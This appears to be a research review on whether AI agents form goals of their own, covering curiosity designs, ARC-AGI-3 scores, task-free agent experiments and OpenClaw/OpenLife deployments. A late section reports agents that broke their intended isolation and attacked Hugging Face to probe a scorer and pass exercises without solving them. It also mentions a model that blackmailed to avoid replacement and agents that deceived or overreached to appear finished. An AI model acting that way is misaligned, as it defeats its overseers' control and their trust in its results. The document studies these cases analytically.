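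Builders can also write the measure of interest into a text file. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put coding agents on a simulated island without a task and gave them a file that described them as curious and easily bored. They also ran a few agents without the file to see how much of the behaviour depended on it.

### Moving the scaffolding inside

Most of these systems keep the machinery for choosing goals outside the model, in prompts, memory files and the harness. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) argue that such systems therefore fall short of real agency. They compare agents along five dimensions: goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows engineers built around it, and "agentive" if these capacities arise inside the system. The assigned agent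 is agentic on this account, since its goal and instructions come from outside and its weights don't change.

Xing and colleagues propose an alternative called the Goal-Identity-Configurator architecture, with a component for each dimension:

- **Goal:** the system breaks large goals down into smaller ones, at several levels.
- **Identity:** it has a representation of itself that changes with experience.
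- **Decision-making:** it tries out actions in a world model, which engineers train separately, before taking them.
- **Self-regulation:** a learned part, the configurator, governs the system's own activity. It might decide, for example, whether a step deserves long planning.
- **Learning:** the system directs its own learning, from both real and simulated experience.

The last component is the furthest from today's coding agents. In a passage quoted by the education researcher Downes (2026), the paper describes an agent that updates its own parameters from its experience in use and also trains on sequences of events it invents with its world model. After repairing the shop's date function, such an agent could practise on a hundred imagined date faults overnight and start the next day with different parameters.

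In a post about *Critique of Agent Model*, Deng wrote that "better agents don't come from better harnesses" but from models that can harness themselves. This is doubtful as a description of current systems, since the choice of harness made up to a sixfold difference in Sobal and colleagues' experiment. It also has a problem as a claim about agency, because where a goal is stored doesn't determine where it came from. A goal that a company trained into a model would be internal, but the model wouldn't have come up with it. The unassigned agent might keep its list of open questions in an ordinary file and still have written every one itself. Breaking goals into smaller ones doesn't supply a first goal either, because it requires a goal to start with.

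### The given goal, one level up

In every design, the engineer decides something that the agent has no say in:

| Design | What the agent works out | What the engineer fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise (Pathak and colleagues) | Where its predictions fail | That surprise is worth seeking, and how the features are learned |
| Progress (Hou and colleagues) | What it can still learn to predict | That improvement is worth seeking, and what to predict |
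| Chosen practice (Gaven and colleagues) | Which goals to practise, and when | The list of goals and the check for success |
| Homeostasis (Keramati and Gutkin) | How to get back to balance | The variables and their set points |
| Tasks in words (Nachkov and colleagues) | The task and the method | The prompt, the tools and the choice of model |

A critic can say that this only moves the given goal up a level. "Be curious" is an instruction, like "fix the failing test", and an agent that obeys it is still carrying out somebody's wishes. Nachkov and colleagues largely agree, writing that such an agent's goals are always constrained by its implementation or its prompt, however vague the prompt.

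The critic is right about the top-level goal, but the goals below it can depend on what the agent learns. A developer who types "fix the failing test" knows what success will look like, but someone who builds an agent to seek progress doesn't know what it will be working on in a month, because that depends on what it has learned by then. An agent that picked its goals at random would also be unpredictable, but its choices wouldn't depend on its experience.

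By the parity argument, a built-in drive doesn't disqualify an agent, since hunger and curiosity are built into people too. But this doesn't show that these agents' drives work like an animal's, so Shea's contrast between imposed purposes and an organism's own can still apply. The squirrel keeps searching for nuts partly because earlier searches succeeded, whereas an agent that seeks progress abandons each goal once it can reliably achieve it. It keeps pursuing only improvement, a goal the engineer chose.

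People can also reject interests they were given, as the man who gave up his family's gambling did. The progress-seeking agents can't do this, because progress at a pointless game counts as much as progress at medicine. Language-model agents come closer, since they can read a criticism of their choices and respond to it. When a user told Nachkov and colleagues' agent to choose more novel tasks, it did so on the next run, but then went back to choosing as it had before because it hadn't saved the advice.

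Better memory would fix that, and an engineer could go further and let the agent rewrite its own measure of interest. But an agent with that power could decide that square-number checkers are fascinating and write them forever. Animals can't do this. A hungry fox, for example, can't decide to stop being hungry, which is much of why it keeps hunting. So for an agent to have lasting interests, it may need a part of its measure that it can't change, and someone or something else will have to set that part.

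## Can AI agents work out a goal and test hypotheses without instructions?

An agent that chooses its own goals still has to find out what its surroundings allow, often without an explanation. Researchers test this ability with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without rules or a stated objective. The best AI models scored below 1% on it in March 2026, and one model reached 99.9% in September. AI agents can therefore work out an unstated goal, at least in small, closed games. It is much less clear that they are setting their own goals when they do this, although the games' designers described the ability that way.

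### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of machine intelligence, describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has several levels, and later levels add new rules or combine earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players must rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

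There are 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which are easier than the rest. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. Scores on different sets can't be compared directly.

Finishing a level isn't enough for a high score, because the player also has to finish it in few actions. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before. The human baseline for a level, h, is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

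S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline to complete a level scores 25% on it, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking and running code don't count as actions. Each level is weighted by its number, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20%.

ARC Prize's statement that humans score 100% means that some people can solve each game, not that everyone can. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of its testers completed every level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

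### One level, step by step

Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, compared how people and a language model played a game called LS20. The player moves around a walled area towards a goal. A figure in the corner of the screen, which the researchers call the key, has to match a figure on the goal before the player can enter. On the first level, the key is facing the wrong way, and stepping on a white plus turns it. A new player knows none of this and has to work it out:

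1. The player presses some keys and sees which part of the picture moves.
2. The player steps on the plus. The key turns, and a flash signals that it now matches the goal.
3. At least two guesses fit what has happened. Perhaps the player has collected the plus, and this opens the goal. Or perhaps the plus turns the key, and the goal opens when the figures match.
4. Walking to the goal won't show which guess is right, because both predict that it will open. Stepping on the plus again will. If the player has collected the plus, nothing more should happen, but if the plus turns the key, the key will turn again and stop matching.
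5. The player steps on the plus, the key turns, and the player can drop the first guess.

One recorded human player went back to the plus and paused for several seconds each time the key turned. The model, a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, treated the plus as an item it had already collected and headed straight for the goal. It identified the mistake several replies later. A player can make this mistake and still finish the first level, because one turn of the key is enough. The second level requires three turns, so a player who still treats the plus as something to collect will reach the goal too early.

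Stepping on the plus again tests a guess, as the assigned agent's trial of 25 April did. In 9 of 18 recorded human sessions, the player turned the key again before entering the goal. The model did so in one of four comparable plays. Aioanei and colleagues suggest that people may have a drive to understand, but acknowledge that the recordings don't show players' motives. A person might go back to the plus for fun or by mistake. The extra moves lower the score for the level, although they may save moves later.

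### From below 1% to 99.9%

When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models it tested, with 0.50% on the semi-private set. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer models scored no higher than Opus 4.6 on the same set, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

To find out why, ARC Prize's staff had coding agents compare 160 recordings of these two models with written solutions to the public games, and checked the findings by hand. In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but didn't turn this into a useful rule. In the game CD82, Opus 4.7 learned within six steps that one key rotated a container and another poured paint from it, but it never planned to point the container the right way and then pour.

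The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated LS20 as Breakout, an arcade game about knocking out bricks with a ball. Success sometimes reinforced a wrong theory. Opus completed the first level of KA59 in 37 actions on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. It kept clicking the targets on the next level, which required matching shapes and pushing them, and never recovered. ARC Prize found that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often named the right one but didn't act on it.

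In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a harness that also preserves the private reasoning the model writes before each move and compacts long histories instead of cutting them off.

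With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, again with the adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness.

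| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Recordings of Astra's play also show that it kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through TU93, a maze with guards. It then added rules for combat and for moving patrols, along with a script that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent must have a world model somewhere in its policy, but Astra also wrote down part of its model in a form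 people could read.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI systems need explicit models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules, no element of chance, and closed-ended goals.

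### What memory contributes

The same model can score very differently depending on what its harness preserves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of its moves with brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

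OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. In the notation for the agent's loop, they changed μ, the function that builds the next memory, but did not change the weights behind the policy π.

The improvement makes sense, because a player testing a hypothesis has to expect something, act, and still remember the expectation when the result arrives. A record of moves might show that the player stepped on the plus twice, but not that the second step was a test of whether the plus had been collected. Without a record of its reasons, the model has to interpret the whole game again before every move, as OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol doing. Some of the failures ARC Prize saw in earlier models may have had the same cause, since those models also played with the standard harness.

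The experiment doesn't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI reports the score only for both together. Memory also wasn't the model's only limitation, since 38.3% is still below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. But later results support the same conclusion. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and at least 96.7% with the adapter at every reasoning level. Gemini 4 Argon's score also nearly doubled with an adapter, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

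The kind of information the harness preserves matters as well as the amount. Aioanei and colleagues added an automatic summary of the game to every turn, including the effects of recent actions and how the player had completed the last level. In runs of ten games, their model completed 41 to 43 levels with the summaries and 45 without them. The summaries took up space in the context window, so the harness had to delete more of the model's own writing.

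### Confirmed rules and rejected guesses

An agent can also keep its hypotheses in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for ARC Prize's competition, in which entries run on limited hardware without internet access. The system uses Codex, so it is a coding agent like the one that repaired the shop's date function, but it has a game to explore as well as files to edit.

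Each agent tests its guesses about a game with short batches of actions. It then saves files listing the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and any scripts it can reuse. The files remain available when the agent starts a new context window, and nobody trains the model's weights on the test games. For LS20, the agent might record that the plus turns the key, and that it has ruled out the idea that the plus gets collected, because the plus still worked on a second visit. Recording the rejected guess is useful because an agent that has lost the earlier conversation might otherwise test it again.

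Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which anyone can view but which doesn't use the 25 public games. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in the final results, according to Faisal, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices, so we can't tell from the score how much the files contributed. The entry by Aioanei and colleagues used the same open model and scored 34.38% at best.

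Other researchers have made hypothesis testing an explicit part of the harness. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the agent must attach a prediction to every batch of actions. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have models write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, and two Claude models scored about 99%.

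These scores come from public games, which anyone designing a harness can study first. A method that suits one game may also be useless in another. In early tests described in *ARC-AGI-3*, one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on a different game.

Experimenting is also different from following an instruction to experiment. An agent whose harness requires a prediction before every move is using a method its engineers chose. Astra's results are better evidence that a model will run experiments unasked, because the standard harness is minimal and the adapter's additions concern what the model remembers. But training may well have taught the model to work this way.

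More checking doesn't always help, either. Aioanei and colleagues trained their model on examples in which it checked its rules against the record of the game. Among replies that stated a rule, the share that included a check rose from 18% to 82%, but the model completed only 55 levels in 30 new games, down from 141 before the training. The trained model also wrote much longer replies under the same time limit, so the extra checks may not have caused the decline. But every training example contained a check, so the model had no chance to learn when to skip one.

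### How people explore the same games

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud as they played the public games. They compared 144 successful attempts by 64 people with 119 by language models in three harnesses. A language model sorted the actions by purpose, and the researchers checked a sample.

Both groups spent much of their time trying to reach a goal and learn something at once. In CN04, for example, one person tried joining some shapes to "see what happens". The researchers then looked at all the actions that people and models took at least partly to gain information:

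| Reason for seeking information | People | Models in harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring something unfamiliar without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Following up an unexpected result | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| A combination of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |

People and models tested hypotheses about equally often, but people were much more likely than models to try something just to see what it did. For example, one player clicked on new purple objects in LF52 without knowing what they were. Some of the models' mixed actions, shown in the last row, could include the same kind of exploring, which may explain part of this gap. People may also have had guesses that they didn't mention.

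When models hadn't yet determined the goal of a level, they had at least one candidate on 79 of 83 occasions, compared with 36 of 57 for people. Models also accepted 593 false rules and people accepted 15, but Liu and colleagues point out that models write down many more explicit, checkable claims. Each group later corrected about three quarters of its mistakes.

Trying things without a hypothesis looks more like the curiosity that researchers build into agents through intrinsic motivation. But the participants had instructions too, because the researchers told them that the goal of each game was unknown and that they should try to win. Clicking on a purple object may be a sensible way to look for an unknown goal, so these recordings can't show whether people would have been just as curious with nothing to win.

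### Finding a goal and forming one

*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting as one of the four abilities its games test. It defines this as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without explicit instructions, and says the agent must decide what to aim for based on "its own intrinsic drive" and cues from the environment. When ARC Prize announced a prize for the best open-source solutions, it similarly said the games reward setting your own goals when the objective isn't clear.

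The games don't test this. Their designers decided what completes each level before anyone played it, and the prompt in ARC Prize's official tests includes the words "Your goal is to win" but doesn't explain what winning involves. ARC Prize (2026) described the task more accurately at launch, saying that an agent must "discover what winning looks like". Its September analysis defined goal-setting as identifying target states with only sparse rewards, and no longer mentioned an intrinsic drive.

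Suppose the shop's developer hides the date test and types, "Make the hidden test pass." The agent can submit an edit and learn whether it passed, but it can't read the test or see an error message. It would have to work out that the test was about dates, and then that the shop puts the day first. This is much harder than the original repair, and doing it well would show more intelligence. But the developer assigns the goal in both cases, and hiding the test only makes it harder to find out what the goal requires.

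One way to tell finding a goal from forming one is to ask whether the agent could be mistaken about what the goal is. A player who thinks the aim of LS20 is to collect plus signs is wrong, because the game's code sets a different goal. Suppose another player loses interest in the game's goal and decides to see all 96 versions of the key, which combine six shapes, four colours and four orientations. Her goal may not be worth pursuing, but she can't be wrong about having chosen it. She could see all 96 and still score zero, just like someone who had no idea how to play. In the official tests, a model that tried this would also run out of moves, because ARC Prize stops it after five times the human number of actions for a level.

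Players in the benchmark set goals that nobody lists for them, such as getting the key to match or luring a guard into a corner, but these are only subgoals of winning.

A better objection is that people often form their own goals by first finding out what others want. An apprentice may spend months learning what her employer counts as a good chair, and eventually care about making good chairs whether or not anyone is paying her. Finding a goal can therefore be an early stage of forming one. But the apprentice also has to endorse the standard, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for endorsement. A model that completes the last level has no opportunity afterwards to show whether it cares about winning.

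Similarly, an agent can think of its own experiment to answer a question it was given. Without being told to, Astra wrote a script that compared its predictions with the guards' movements in TU93, but the script helped to answer the question of how to win, which came with the prompt. The unassigned agent in the shop's repository came up with both its search for misdated orders and the question the search was supposed to answer.

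The person who stepped back onto the plus in LS20 is a borderline case. The goal was already open, so the player could complete that level without knowing what the plus did. But the answer might still help on the next level, and the player had good reason to expect one. Aioanei and colleagues propose an open-ended test in which players could pose their own questions and return to unresolved ones after succeeding. To separate curiosity from preparation, such a test would need some puzzles whose answers could never help players win, and the players would have to know this. If an agent still used moves on one of those puzzles, it would be much harder to attribute the question to the instruction to win.

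## What do AI agents do without a task, or beyond the one they were given?

Since 2025, several researchers have run agents without a goal, told them they could do as they liked, and recorded what they did. Some agents designed algorithms or built towers, and others reread the same files until time ran out. But every agent needs some opening text, so it is hard to tell whether its behavior comes from the model's own tendencies or from that text.

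### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the model reasoned and used tools until it produced a final response, which the harness fed into the next cycle as a private note from the agent to itself. The agent could write, read, search and delete entries in a memory that lasted for the whole run. It could also message a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It had no other tools, so it couldn't run code.

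Every cycle began with the same instruction, which described the model as "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also required all activity to originate from the agent, and ended with "Enjoy!"

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Building projects | Studying its own methods | Philosophising |
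|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent took ant colonies as its topic, invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants also mark bad routes, and wrote a program to test it. Since it couldn't run the program, it worked through the steps in text and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes about itself, so it made its next prediction less specific. An Opus agent started with the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same when every plank has been replaced, moved on to Gödel's theorems, and then applied Uexküll's idea of the Umwelt to itself.

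Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from the models' training on text written by people, and does not claim that the patterns show self-awareness. GPT-5 and o3 treated freedom as a project to manage, probably because training gave them a strong bias towards finishing tasks.

The consistency within each model is weaker evidence of a settled tendency than it looks. Szeider set the models to choose their words with little randomness and started every run with the same text, so three runs of one model were likely to be similar, although Grok's still diverged. The operator's replies also had an effect. After the operator told one Gemini agent that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free, it chose emergence as its first topic.

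The agents' writing about their inner lives is even weaker evidence. Szeider asked each model to rate, from 1 to 10, how much experience the agent in each recorded history had. The same history could get anything from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it.

### Giving agents something to work on

The agent built by Nachkov and colleagues read any message from the user, then set its task in a separate step. If the user had asked for something, the agent could refine or replace the request. It chose stock exercises such as leap-year checkers, and it repeated itself. It also failed to recognise itself. It could find the program that ran it and answer questions about "the agent" in that code, but it didn't connect the code with itself when asked about "you". An agent with this weakness might also fail to recognise an old goal in its files as one it had set.

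Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, built four folders of records for imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The records contained gaps and inconsistencies, some of which an agent could find only by comparing files, much like the shop's misdated orders. Nothing in a folder changed unless the agent changed it, so no new file or message from a colleague arrived to prompt an action, as might happen in an office. Whatever led the agent to act had to come from the model, the instructions or a file the agent had chosen to open.

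Ten models, most small or old by current standards, went through 1,800 runs with open prompts such as "Do what you want." They read the records in 96.9% of the runs. In 80.3%, they wrote no file and continued until they ran out of turns or time. When explicitly told to write a short summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half.

Nine of the models named at least one of the problems in 72% of their open-ended runs, but worked on one in only 4.3%. The unassigned agent, which investigated the odd dates it noticed, would have been unusual in this group. In about a third of the runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no tool for asking anyone.

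Stronger models did far more in a more inviting environment. Cloos and colleagues put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on their simulated island for 30 hours each, with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents stacked towers, bowled with the rock, and made up rules, such as having to circle a monument by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground. One agent cancelled its own juggling record after working out that the "catches" were too quick for the cube to have left its grasp.

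They also did experiments, as the unassigned agent did. After a throw in mid-jump went unusually far, one agent guessed that a thrown block inherits some of the thrower's speed. If so, a throw made while falling should go less far, and it did when the agent tried it. Six agents discovered that they could throw much higher in mid-jump, which the researchers hadn't known about their simulator.

Besides the file about their curiosity, the island agents were given an opening text that called each of them "a being living in your world", and whenever one stopped, it automatically received a message to continue. But this encouraging wording can't explain all of their behavior, because agents running Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored only about a fifth as high on the researchers' measures of play.

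The models' surroundings probably also affected what they did. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of Szeider's runs, where it had little to work with except its own notes, while a later Opus model that had a rock to throw went bowling. This behaviour isn't enough to show that either model has a lasting interest in what it did.

### Agents that wake on a timer

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer and wakes it on a timer. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there appeared to be founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete.

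*Form Without Function* (2026) explains how agents came to post on Moltbook. When an agent joins, it adds an item to the checklist it goes through every 30 minutes by default. For this item, the agent fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook and follows them, which means checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. An agent could therefore post all night without anyone prompting it and still be following standing instructions.

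Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people had intervened. An agent that posts only when its timer wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post immediately will make the intervals less even. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account that posts every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores above 1. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Li also traced six of the episodes that attracted attention, and none clearly began with an autonomous account.

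*Autoreflection* (2026) objects that irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was involved. An agent might wake early because someone mentioned it, miss a turn because a laptop was off, or decide not to post. Li's 54.8% may therefore be too high. The regular timing behind the 15.3% figure shows only that nobody interrupted the checklist, not that the agent chose what was on it.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that OpenClaw agents readily asked their operators for detailed instructions, even when the operators had told them to act autonomously. Most actions that looked autonomous involved a person at some point, for example to restart a job or trigger the timer by hand.

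Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, modified OpenClaw to encourage independence. Their six agents ran for about twelve weeks with internet access, long-term memory and a budget that they depended on to keep running. The researchers counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. At first, almost no messages were spontaneous. In late April the researchers removed a default instruction that began "You have no independent goals", stopped telling the agents to stay silent when idle, and described them as artificial life. Spontaneous messages then rose steeply.

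Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what emerged on its own from what the new wording produced. The default instruction they removed may also help explain why the agents in *Agents of Chaos* were so deferential.

The OpenLife agents wrote essays, composed more than a thousand pieces of music and built websites without being told to. But they couldn't support themselves. One sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, while the researchers kept the agents running with a basic income of $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model good at solving the problems people give it is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep itself running.

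### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents with a task sometimes go well beyond it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises attacked Hugging Face. The fullest independent account of their motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given exercises that were unintentionally impossible. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could pass without solving the exercise, rather than to steal the answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The agents recognised that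 the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway.

Learning about the scorer looks like a subgoal, because it was useful only if it led to a pass. If so, the agents should have stopped probing the site once it was no longer useful to them. Activity did drop after the attack revealed little about scoring, but many of the agents' runs had also ended by then, so the drop is inconclusive.

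The attack was a subgoal, but it is less obvious which goal it served. OpenAI had asked the agents to solve an exercise in a particular way, and they were trying to pass without doing so. So the attack served the goal of getting a good score. That isn't quite the goal in the prompt, though training may well have rewarded it. In Shea's view, this goal wouldn't become the agents' own just because OpenAI disliked it.

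Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit even that goal. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own exercise, to get information for the others. An agent that wanted only its own pass wouldn't do this. Some of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they were giving up less than it seems, but that doesn't explain why they helped. METR mentions a general inclination to help "peers". This is the best candidate in the incident for a goal beyond the given one, though it could also be ordinary trained helpfulness directed at other agents.

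### Rogue, unreflective or badly managed?

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, published in the magazine Noema, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory because it requires a system intelligent enough to cope with anything in the real world but unable to see when following an instruction literally has become absurd. They think general intelligence includes the ability to question a plan that keeps failing in practice. In their view, language models can't do this because they are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story their context has begun. The July attack would then show the limits of the models' intelligence rather than a will of their own.

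The opposing view is that agents can pursue a goal their developers never intended, and can keep pursuing it when they know it is out of bounds. METR's evidence supports this view better than it supports Archer and Suhendra's account, because the agents did question their plans. Many concluded that their exercise was impossible and changed their approach, and they also saw that the attack was wrong. One agent in the *Brief independent investigation* called the attack malicious and took no part.

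Archer and Suhendra could reply that this agent was also extending a plot, about a well-behaved assistant. But if joining and refusing both count as extending a plot, the description doesn't help anyone predict what an agent will do, which is what Dennett asks of a good description. An agent can also, without contradiction, question its methods, and even their morality, but not what it is trying to achieve, as embezzlers do.

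Masumori and colleagues suggest that language models may already have a latent disposition to maintain themselves. They cite an experiment, which Archer and Suhendra also discuss, in which a model used blackmail to avoid being replaced. The July attack gives this idea little support, since some agents ended their own runs to help the group. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to appear to have finished them. But it knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

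Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that this vocabulary distracts from the design of the test environment and the decisions of OpenAI's managers. They have a point, but it leaves open what the agents' goals were, because a company can be fully responsible for agents that pursue a goal it didn't intend.

### Telling a goal from a response to the prompt

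Suppose the agent with no assigned task has looked into the shop's misdated orders once. It might want to know what happened to them, or it might only be responding to an invitation to use the session as it chose. Researchers could start to investigate this by running the same model in the same repository with dozens of different opening prompts, including some that suggest it rest.

Kozachek and Srivastava tried several rewordings of the prompt on two small models, and each model kept its general style. Llama 3.1 8B's files were always generic filler, while Qwen2.5 7B wrote few files but got its facts right. However, the rates of particular behaviors varied widely between wordings. In one scenario, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, none with one rewording and all with another, although the three prompts meant much the same.

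Larger changes to the framing can affect an agent's behaviour even when the task is harmless. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 agents in scenarios with no harmful requests. How often the agents misbehaved depended strongly on their persona and on whether the scenario was framed as real. If an agent shows a goal under only one wording, the goal probably comes from that wording.

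A goal should also persist after a restart. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, one of the island agents checked a list of the figures it had already made and then laid out a new one with its cubes. This persistence is impressive, but the list may have acted as a prompt. Deleting notes can show what they contribute. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's files, the average number of towers it built in a later test fell from six to two, while its scores on three other tasks stayed the same.

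In the shop, researchers could delete the notes about the orders and see whether the agent takes up the question again. If it does, and fresh agents do too, the model generally tends to investigate odd records. Researchers could also add an equally prominent question, written by someone else, to the notes. An agent that pursues whatever it finds there is following the notes. We would have better evidence of a goal if the agent returned to its own question and left the other one alone.

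Most of these agents could explore without giving up anything else they were doing. Researchers could give the agent 50 commands and two things to do, the question about the orders and another activity it reliably chooses when it has commands to spare. They could then raise the number of commands the question requires and measure how much of the other activity the agent gives up. The sacrifice has to matter to the agent, since an agent that has stopped trying to protect its score loses nothing by risking it. The OpenLife budget is hard to interpret for a different reason. The researchers had designed the agents to pursue their own survival, so the agents might have been following instructions when they saved money.

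Kozachek and Srivastava's folders don't change, which makes it easier to tell where an action came from, but researchers can't use them to test whether an agent resists distraction. The OpenLife agents often got distracted. One built a game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one, and another acted on an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. Researchers could test for this in the shop by having a stranger make a request halfway through the inquiry.

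An agent stuck in a loop would also ignore every interruption, so some interruptions should be relevant to the question the agent is investigating. For example, a note in the repository might say that the November dates are delivery dates and nothing is wrong. An agent that wanted to know why those orders were dated so late would check whether the note was true and, if it was, stop looking.
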